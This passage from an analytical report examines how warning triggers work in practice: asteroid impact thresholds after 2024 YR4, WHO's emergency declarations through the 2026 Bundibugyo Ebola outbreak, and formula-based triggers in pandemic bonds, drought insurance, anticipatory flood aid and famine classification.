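Most of the failures came in the first week. Astronomers who track orbits watch the published risk lists, but those who measure an asteroid's size and composition generally don't, and no automatic system alerted them. They missed the chance to use NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii, which could have observed the asteroid until 2 January. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed it only until about 29 December, the day the Torino rating first rose to 1. A good radar measurement might have ruled out an impact before any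 government heard of the threat. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed the asteroid for a few days longer, but it had collapsed in 2020.

The warning at a 1 per cent impact probability came a month too late for these astronomers. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so the threshold for alerting them should be far lower than the threshold for alerting governments. IAWN tried this in April 2025, when it sent an experimental automatic alert after another asteroid, 2025 FA22, briefly reached level 1 on the Torino scale.

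Searches of old images also went badly. The asteroid had been bright enough to photograph in 2016, and one good image from that year might have settled whether it would hit Earth, but astronomers searched multiple archives without finding one. Micheli and colleagues want a more streamlined way to search. Public communication went better, although one newspaper redrew the risk corridor to include countries that were never in danger, and others copied the map.

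Warnings may soon become more common. Borzych expects the Vera Rubin Observatory and NASA's NEO Surveyor to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Better telescopes will also rule out many threats sooner, so nobody knows how many more will reach 1 per cent. If the number rises sharply, governments may start to ignore the warnings.

### What the trigger required

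The first threshold is worded as a duty (IAWN "shall warn"), while the other two are recommendations. IAWN's members sign only a statement of intent, so the duty to warn doesn't come from a treaty.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 had arguably crossed the threshold for planning space missions when SMPAG decided to wait. Its estimated size was 40 to 90 metres, so it might have been under 50. But when astronomers have only brightness to go on, the rules treat any object brighter than a set magnitude as over 50 metres, and 2024 YR4 was well above that brightness. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance, and that SMPAG's members expected to lose little time by waiting until late April or May for better data.

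The decision was reasonable, because a few more weeks of observation were likely to settle the question, and some teams studied possible missions informally anyway. It would have been harder to defend if the asteroid had faded from view with a 10 per cent chance of impact. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* describes simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggest that one spacecraft could push a 90-metre asteroid off course by hitting it. But the push would need ten years to take effect, and the possible impact was less than eight years away. A NASA team found that a scouting mission could in theory leave in December 2025, but its leader, Brent Barbee, said that one couldn't be ready that soon with current technology.

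### Who would order a deflection?

No agreement determines who would decide to deflect an asteroid or who would pay. SMPAG can recommend a mission, but a government would have to fund and launch it. The countries best able to do so may not be the ones in danger. The corridor for 2024 YR4 included Lagos and Mumbai but no US territory, and some specialists wondered whether the United States would help freely, ask for something in return or do nothing.

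The opposite problem is a government that acts alone. *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* warns that current arrangements can't reliably stop a single powerful state from launching a mission that others don't want. Other countries would have good reason to object, because a push that is too weak moves the point of impact along the corridor, possibly from one country to another. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground. This rule hasn't been tested for damage caused by an asteroid that the object has diverted.

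Nuclear devices raise a more direct legal problem. They may be the only option when time is short or the asteroid is large, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to carry out any nuclear explosion in outer space, whatever its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth or stationing them in space, though it is debatable whether this covers a device sent straight to an asteroid. A state could leave the test ban treaty with three months' notice. Amending it would take a majority of its members, including the United States, Britain and Russia. The UN Security Council might also authorise an explosion, but its power to override the treaties is open to dispute, and any permanent member could veto the attempt. China and France never joined the test ban treaty, so it does not bind them.

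Governments could agree in advance on who may authorise a nuclear mission and at what probability of impact. They could also agree on how to share the cost and how to compensate a country harmed by a failed deflection.

### Why the warning worked, and where it might not

The trigger worked mainly because the data were open. Observatories sent their measurements to a public clearing house, three centres calculated the probability independently, and all three estimates had passed 1 per cent by the same day. The peak estimates differed by almost a percentage point, but none was close to 10 per cent, so the disagreement didn't affect the response. Setting a threshold also doesn't change an asteroid's path, and no government gains by hiding an asteroid. Notification cost little, so a false alarm rate of nearly 99 per cent was acceptable.

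Few other dangers have all these features. A government can conceal an outbreak to protect its trade, and a rival can raise or disguise its nuclear readiness in response to a known trigger. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. Geologists can't calculate when a supervolcano will erupt from a few weeks of measurements.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 also did not test whether governments would accept a costly response. It threatened a city rather than civilisation, and the probability of impact fell before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft or evacuate people.

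## Pandemics: emergencies declared by the World Health Organization

A country that reports a disease outbreak, unlike one that reports an asteroid, can lose tourists and export orders within days, and its government usually holds most of the early evidence. States have nevertheless agreed on a trigger for outbreaks, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a PHEIC under a definition that sets no numerical threshold.

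The International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, contain the rules for declaring these emergencies. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Their 2024 amendments, which took effect in September 2025, added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency.

### From the first report to the end of an emergency

Health officials in the affected country begin with four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

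- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict trade or travel?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the answers. The question about trade and travel is odd because officials have to predict how other governments will react. The terms "serious" and "significant" also have no fixed meaning. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve reporting.

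WHO can also follow up news reports and other unofficial sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

A notified event becomes a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) only if the Director-General determines that it is extraordinary, that it poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and that it may require a coordinated international response. Because these conditions concern what might happen, the Director-General can declare a PHEIC before many people have died.

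The Director-General consults the affected government and an Emergency Committee of experts, whom the Director-General selects for each event. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. It only gives advice, and neither it nor the affected government has a veto.

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO has nonetheless kept renewing its polio recommendations since 2014. The emergency ends when the Director-General, again advised by the committee, decides that the event no longer meets the definition.

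### What a declaration can compel

A declaration compels governments to do very little, because the regulations define the temporary recommendations issued with it as non-binding advice. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, a declaration's main practical results are information for all states, a committee to advise the Director-General, and the recommendations. A declaration also lets WHO share a government's report with all other states, which it generally can't do otherwise unless certain other conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread.

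WHO can't send investigators into a country without consent, fine a government or overturn a travel ban. Countries may go further than WHO recommends if they have scientific grounds and no milder measure would protect them as well. A government that turns travellers or goods away must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why. WHO can ask it to reconsider, but the regulations contain no penalty for refusing.

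### Nine declarations

| Event | First notice | Declared | Cases and deaths by then | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 25 confirmed cases; 59 suspected deaths in Mexico City | August 2010 |
| Polio | Long-standing disease | 5 May 2014 | 68 cases so far that year | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases; 932 deaths | March 2016 |
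| Zika and birth defects | October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 4,783 suspected birth defects in Brazil; 76 deaths | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases; almost 1,700 deaths | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 7,818 cases; 170 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 17,186 cases; 77 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new strain | September 2023 (first detected) | 14 August 2024 | Over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in 2024 | September 2025 |
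| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 15 May 2026 (laboratory result) | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases; 80 suspected deaths | Still in force |

The number of cases at the time of declaration ranges from about 25 to more than 17,000. Some of this variation makes sense, since a few cases of a new influenza virus can be more dangerous to the world than thousands of cases of mpox. The differences in timing between Ebola outbreaks are harder to explain. WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency in West Africa, 350 days in Kivu and two days in 2026.

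### West Africa, 2014

The West African epidemic probably began with a child in Guinea in December 2013. Ebola had spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of May 2014, but WHO did not convene an Emergency Committee until 6 August, 136 days after the first notice. The committee took two days to agree unanimously that the epidemic was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

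Internal documents published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. Some feared that the affected countries would see it as hostile and that it would damage their economies. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, called the delays unjustifiable. Nearly all the delay came before the experts were consulted. The epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Nobody knows how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented.

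### COVID-19, January 2020

WHO's office in China picked up a notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Emergency Committee first met on 22 and 23 January, when there were 581 confirmed cases, and its 15 members were almost evenly split. Those against a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad and the lack of data. Several also thought it was too early because the PHEIC was "restrictive and binary", with nothing between an emergency and no emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare a PHEIC.

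A week later, the number of confirmed cases had risen more than thirteenfold, partly because China was testing more people. The virus was also spreading between people in other countries. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. Jee, a member of the committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so that they could prepare.

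The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The panel was more critical of what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many acted only in March, around the time Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time. The week's delay in January probably mattered less than the weeks governments lost after the declaration.

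### Ebola, 2026

WHO acted much faster in 2026. In Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), four health workers died within four days. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Uganda confirmed two cases in travellers from the DRC on 15 and 16 May, and Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May. (An account from WHO's regional office for Africa gives the date as 16 May.)

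In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, Tedros said that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee. The regulations allow this. If the Director-General and the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, the committee only has to advise on the recommendations. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the DRC, but these came from the first 13 samples, which suggested that many more people were infected. WHO declared an emergency partly because it did not know the outbreak's true size, whereas in January 2020 some committee members had wanted to wait because they lacked data.

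The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. By the committee's second meeting on 18 August, the DRC had reported about 5,000 cases. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) adds that the true number of infections could be three to four times higher. The committee warned that the epidemic could outgrow the one in West Africa. It blamed armed conflict, distrust of the authorities and poor coordination, and found that basic measures such as contact tracing were not reaching enough people. It praised Uganda for quickly controlling its outbreak. The same declaration covered both countries, so the contrast between them suggests that local conditions mattered more than the declaration.

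When the committee met for a third time on 17 November, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases. Of the 720 people who died in the previous three weeks, 452 died outside treatment centres. Tedros kept the PHEIC in force and issued new recommendations on 25 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) put the totals on 24 November at over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, more than half the death toll of the West African epidemic.

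The declaration also set a target date for research. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), took 17 May as the start of its 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of an emergency. The 100 days ended on 25 August. Three months later, WHO was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments.

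### How consistently have committees applied the criteria?

In 2020 the public health researcher Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks. They found that committees often interpreted the three conditions vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an event met.

In April 2019, the committee on the Kivu Ebola epidemic advised against a declaration because it saw "no added benefit" in one. That reasoning had some basis, since WHO was already coordinating a large response and had a vaccine, but added benefit is not one of the three conditions. In June the disease crossed into Uganda, and the committee still advised against a declaration, partly because it might harm the DRC's economy. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. If committees may weigh the benefits of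 declaring, governments can't predict their advice from the published definition.

The Director-General can also disagree with the committee. In July 2022, six members favoured declaring an emergency for mpox and nine opposed it, but Tedros declared one.

Politics may also affect the timing. In a 2018 study, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika. They found that the more severe outbreaks did not get faster declarations, and suggested that WHO moved more quickly once Americans were infected. Three outbreaks are too few to establish this, especially since infections among Americans may also be a sign that a disease has spread widely. Iris Hunger, in another 2018 study of the early declarations, judged the international system to be robust.

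### Money, travel bans and behaviour

Money often follows a declaration, but the declaration may not be the cause. A week after the Kivu declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. In February 2016, a week after the Zika declaration, President Obama asked for about $1.8 billion from Congress, which took until September to approve $1.1 billion. Both outbreaks were getting worse, so donors might have paid anyway. By 20 May 2026, WHO had released $3.9 million from its own emergency fund, a small sum for an epidemic of this kind. The fund can pay without a PHEIC, and the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which the next section covers, paid out under a separate formula.

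There is some evidence that affected countries change their response after a declaration. After the Kivu declaration, the DRC's president took direct charge of the response, and the health minister resigned in protest. Uganda postponed its 2026 Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people, though it might have done so without the PHEIC.

Declarations have failed to prevent travel bans. The Stocking panel found that during the West African Ebola epidemic, almost a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop has argued that the declaration may have provoked some of these measures. This is hard to test because WHO and its members can both be responding to the same bad news.

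In May 2026 WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated the advice against suspending flights or refusing entry. The United States nevertheless suspended entry for travellers from Uganda. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), Tedros said in Kampala in June that such restrictions were unnecessary, since Uganda was reporting openly, and that they mainly hurt its economy. In July the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, asked Washington to lift the suspension. Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026) reports that all 836 people Uganda had identified as contacts of patients had completed monitoring by then.

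### Why governments may hesitate to report

Governments have long known that reporting an outbreak can hurt their economies. Under the 1969 regulations, some countries hid outbreaks for this reason, as the epidemiologist David Heymann recalls in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

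Travel bans had some effect against COVID-19, although WHO's usual reply is that they don't work. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that closing off Wuhan reduced the number of cases exported to other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February, though it delayed the epidemic in the rest of China by only three to five days. New Zealand kept its borders closed long enough to vaccinate most of its people before the virus spread widely. A ban can therefore be reasonable for the country that imposes it, even if it discourages other governments from reporting outbreaks. This makes the problem harder to solve, because governments that follow the science won't always give up bans.

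### The phases of 2009

In 2009 WHO also had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, based on how far a new virus had spread and not on how many people it killed. Phase 5 meant sustained spread in communities in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a full pandemic, meant there was also sustained community spread in at least one country in another region. WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 5 in the last week of April 2009 and declared phase 6 on 11 June.

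Most people who caught H1N1 had a mild illness, and critics accused WHO of causing needless alarm. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so the declaration committed them to large purchases. In May, WHO had removed a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website. This removal and the secrecy about who sat on the Emergency Committee led to accusations that WHO had changed its definition to benefit vaccine makers.

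An official review led by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In WHO's defence, nobody knew in June 2009 how severe the pandemic would be. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and a later study estimated the true number at between 150,000 and 575,000. Even so, the phases were a poor trigger for government purchases, because they measured geographical spread and the purchases should also have depended on severity.

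In 2013 WHO replaced the scale with four broad phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments instead of automatically following the global phase. It now assesses the severity of influenza separately, based on how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much it strains health services.

### The pandemic emergency

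The pandemic emergency is the highest alert under the amended regulations. It applies to any communicable disease, whereas a PHEIC can also cover chemical or radioactive dangers. The event must be a PHEIC and meet all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
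- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The conditions on spread, health systems and disruption can each be met by existing harm or a high risk of harm, so on paper the Director-General does not have to wait for hospitals to fill. But "high risk" has no numerical threshold, and a cautious Director-General could still wait for visible harm. The condition on international action concerns the response needed, not the likelihood or amount of harm.

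The definition partly answers the complaint of 2009, because a mild disease that spread everywhere would not overwhelm hospitals. It still doesn't mention deaths. The 2026 Ebola epidemic has killed almost half the people with confirmed infections, and WHO has found that it is not a pandemic emergency. That is consistent with the text, since the disease has not spread widely within several states. The two levels compare as follows:

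| | PHEIC | Pandemic emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Risk of international spread and possible need for coordination | Wide spread, overwhelmed health systems and disruption, or a high risk of each |
| Level | An "extraordinary" event | All the conditions together |
| Decider | Director-General | Director-General |
| Consequence | Non-binding recommendations; WHO helps countries obtain medical products | The same, plus a share of vaccines and other products once the Pandemic Agreement is in force |
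| Exit rule | Event no longer meets the definition | Event no longer meets the definition |

For now, the higher level mostly adds a stronger warning. It does not empower the Director-General to impose lockdowns or vaccination, contrary to some of its opponents' claims.

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they needed their parliaments' approval first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mainly a fear of losing sovereignty. The older text still applies to states that rejected the amendments, and it is unclear what legal effect a pandemic emergency would have for them.

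### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It has no trigger of its own and relies on the Director-General's declarations under the regulations. Its most concrete commitment is that, in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

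In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The exchange addresses this grievance. If sharing samples earned a country a claim to the resulting products, its government would have a stronger reason to report an outbreak.

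The details belong in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The Assembly had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026, but negotiators had not finished it. In July they agreed that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). Until they succeed, a pandemic emergency would not give any country a right to vaccines.

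### Setting the trigger better

The most common proposal is to add an earlier alert tier. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate alert in 2015, and the split over COVID-19 strengthened the case, because members who found the PHEIC too binary had no lesser alert to recommend. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, governments rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of a PHEIC. One objection is that an extra level makes it easier for officials to stop short of declaring a PHEIC. WHO already grades risk informally. In May 2026 it rated the risk from Ebola as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the region, and low for most other countries. But these ratings have no fixed consequences, so they only partly substitute for a tiered threshold.

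Regional bodies may fill some of the gap. Africa CDC can declare a public health emergency of continental security, and it did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared a PHEIC.

The Independent Panel recommended clear, objective and published criteria for a PHEIC, and a precautionary approach to respiratory infections. Publishing how committees interpret "extraordinary" would make their advice easier to predict and challenge. A single case threshold would work badly, because the same count indicates different levels of risk for influenza and mpox, and a government could stay below it by testing fewer people. Separate guidelines for different types of disease would be more useful, though they would work least well for a completely new pathogen.

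*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for declaring a PHEIC. This would have favoured an early declaration in West Africa, where the epidemic quickly overwhelmed health services. It would have helped less in January 2020, because China had many more doctors and laboratories than the West African countries, even though the rest of the world needed a warning.

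WHO could also use a formula to decide when the committee meets, and leave the declaration to judgement. For instance, a rule might require WHO to convene the committee within three days whenever a laboratory confirms a dangerous virus in two countries. Such a rule would have led to a meeting in spring 2014. Meetings would cost little, so many false alarms would be acceptable.

None of these changes would stop other countries from punishing a government that reports an outbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government expects reporting to bring travel bans that cost it $1 billion, and early help that would save it $3 billion if the outbreak proves serious. By the cost-loss rule, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious outbreak is above 33 per cent. If an international fund repaid $800 million of the losses, that threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. Most outbreaks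 reported at such a low probability would be minor, so donors would have to accept in advance that the fund would pay for many false alarms.

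## Disaster finance and famine warnings: triggers that work by formula

A committee's doubts helped delay the declaration for the Kivu Ebola epidemic in the DRC by almost a year. A formula trigger should avoid such delays, because nobody has to make a decision once the data meet the conditions. Insurers and aid agencies have used formulas for epidemics, droughts, floods and famines. Apart from COVID-19, these disasters were far smaller than a global catastrophe, but they provide the best evidence of how formulas work when money depends on them.

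### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Donors were slow to fund the response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. WHO estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*. In 2016 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to have money ready for the next epidemic. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, promised in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

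The facility had two parts. A steering body could make payments from a cash fund at its discretion. The larger part was insurance worth up to $425 million, for which investors bought $320 million of bonds and took on $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. Donors paid the investors a yearly return, and the investors lost some or all of their money if an epidemic met the formula. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, which COVID-19 met one by one:

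| Condition | Level | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250 | By 23 January 2020 |
| Deaths | 250 in countries that can borrow from the World Bank, which include China | Early February |
| Confirmation | Over 20% of cases confirmed | By late February |
| Spread | At least two countries with 20 deaths each | Late February, when Iran reported 26 deaths |
| Waiting period | 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak | 24 March |
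| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries | 31 March, but not established until mid-April |

The growth condition caused the last delay. An independent firm, AIR Worldwide, had to compare new cases in one week with those in the next. Its first calculation showed too little growth, perhaps because cases were falling in China, according to the trade publication Artemis in *IBRD CAR 111-112*. The second showed that the outbreak had met the condition on 31 March, but it needed data up to 13 April. The result came out on 17 April, eleven weeks after WHO declared a PHEIC.

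The insurance paid $195.84 million, which the steering body divided among 64 countries on 27 April, an average of about $3 million each. In the scheme's defence, the poorest countries had only 4,653 recorded cases, 0.62 per cent of the world total, when the formula was met, so the money could still have helped them prepare. However, many of them had few tests and probably missed most infections. The last transfers were not complete until September, for reasons unrelated to the formula.

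The insurance paid nothing for the Kivu epidemic. By December 2018 Ebola had killed more than 250 people in the DRC, enough for a $45 million payout if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. By June 2019, with almost 1,400 deaths, the payout would have been about $90 million, but Uganda had recorded only four deaths. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) replies that the designers meant the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so critics should dispute that choice rather than the formula. But a fund that waits for deaths in a second country is badly designed for stopping a disease at the border. The steering body partly made up for the missing payout by paying $50 million from the cash fund in 2019.

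Investors earned 6.9 per cent a year on the safer bonds and 11.5 per cent on the riskier ones, one and a half to two times the yearly losses that the modellers expected. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that investors had made up to $64 million in profit by July 2019. When the pandemic came, holders of the riskier bonds lost their whole investment, after earning about a third of it in interest. Holders of the safer bonds lost a sixth of theirs but had earned slightly more than that in interest. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the life of the scheme, which was less than they got back.

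But they were lucky, and a good result doesn't show that the insurance was worth buying. The Center for Global Development argues that it wasn't, because the World Bank was paying about $36 million a year to avoid a loss it could easily bear. The Bank's yearly payments to poor countries routinely rose or fell by more than the insured sum. It could have lent or granted the money itself sooner. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

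The formula was slow partly because the risk was sold to investors. Madhav and colleagues suggest that investors wanted proof that an epidemic was real and still growing before they lost their money. Case counts are also erratic early in an outbreak, and the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* suggests that the designers may have chosen 12 weeks to let them settle. Each extra condition reduced the chance of a false alarm but made a late payment more likely.

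### Basis risk and Malawi's drought

Basis risk is the chance that a formula's result won't match the harm. A scheme may pay when little has gone wrong or, as in Malawi in 2016, fail to pay during a disaster.

Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), which the African Union set up in 2012. ARC's model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a typical crop has had enough water. It then combines any shortfall with poverty data to estimate how many people the drought has affected and what it would cost to help them. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi paid $4.7 million, and ARC would pay up to $30 million if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected.

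The model's estimate was 20,594 people. In May 2016 Malawi's government, working with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid, more than 300 times as many. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a bad harvest in 2015 had already emptied the country's grain reserves, but that can't explain such a large gap.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the rainfall data were right but the model assumed the wrong variety of maize. It assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many had switched to a 90-day variety, for which the rain had fallen at the wrong times. With the crop corrected, the model showed a severe drought, and ARC agreed in November to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the government declared an emergency, and covered about 2 per cent of the estimated cost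 of the response.

ActionAid campaigns against this kind of insurance, but ARC's own account supports the main facts. Malawi had also had an earlier scheme that used average rainfall across the whole country. It never paid out, because whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the trigger level.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season, but it later returned to ARC and received $11.2 million after the 2024 drought, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024). In 2016, ARC needed months of fieldwork to establish that its formula was wrong. Independent evaluators have since recommended a standard, faster process for cases of basis risk, and African Risk Capacity (2025) agreed.

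### Paying before the disaster

Forecast-based aid pays out before any harm has occurred. Planners run a forecasting model on past years and count, for each possible trigger level, how many floods it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. They choose a level by weighing the cost of acting against the loss it would prevent. An earlier forecast leaves more time to help but is less certain, so some schemes have two stages.

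In 2020, the UN's emergency fund, CERF, paid for a flood-aid scheme on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies would begin preparing when a forecast about ten days ahead gave a more than 50 per cent chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They would release the aid if a five-day forecast also showed the river passing a set height. Both triggers were met that July, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

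In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. The recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were also eating better and had taken on less expensive debt. This is good evidence that the money helped, but it doesn't show how much better early cash is than the same cash a few weeks later.

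Evaluators know much less about money spent on disasters that don't happen, because they usually study floods and droughts that did. It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong. In June 2020 CERF released $15 million for Somalia after analysts projected that 3.5 million people would face a food crisis by September. The later estimate was 2.1 million. The aid may have prevented some of the hunger, or the projection may have been too high.

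Aid sent on a false alarm can still do good, since a poor family can use $53 even if no flood comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that aid costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of harm in a flood. Under the cost-loss rule, the aid is worth sending if the chance of a flood is above 33 per cent. If the same aid would still do $600,000 worth of good without a flood, a false alarm wastes only $400,000 and the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Planners can therefore set a lower trigger for cash or vaccines than for moving people from their homes.

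### Three numbers for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations, sorts areas into five phases of hunger. The fifth is famine, which requires all three of these conditions:

| Quantity | Level |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | 20% |
| Acute malnutrition among young children | 30% by weight and height, or usually 15% by arm measurement |
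| Deaths from hunger, or from hunger and disease together | 2 per 10,000 people a day, or 4 per 10,000 children under five |

A disaster that reaches these levels is already well advanced. The World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?* estimates the population of Gaza Governorate at 937,000. In a population of that size, the death threshold is about 190 deaths a day. In Somalia in 2011, roughly half of the estimated 258,000 famine deaths occurred before the UN declared a famine.

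When analysts find signs of famine, or can't agree whether there is one, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts checks their work. The committee began its fifth review of Gaza on 4 August 2025 and published *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) on 22 August. In Gaza Governorate, the data showed that hunger and malnutrition had passed their thresholds, but the analysts could not reach a conclusion about deaths. The committee classified the area as in "famine with reasonable evidence". FEWS NET (2025), a famine warning service funded by the US government, explains that this category requires direct evidence that an area has reached two of the thresholds and a reasonable inference that it has probably reached the third.

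The committee judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse, but did not classify it because there was too little evidence. Fighting and restrictions on access can therefore prevent a famine classification where one is most needed. Aid agencies had planned a proper household survey during the early 2025 ceasefire, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

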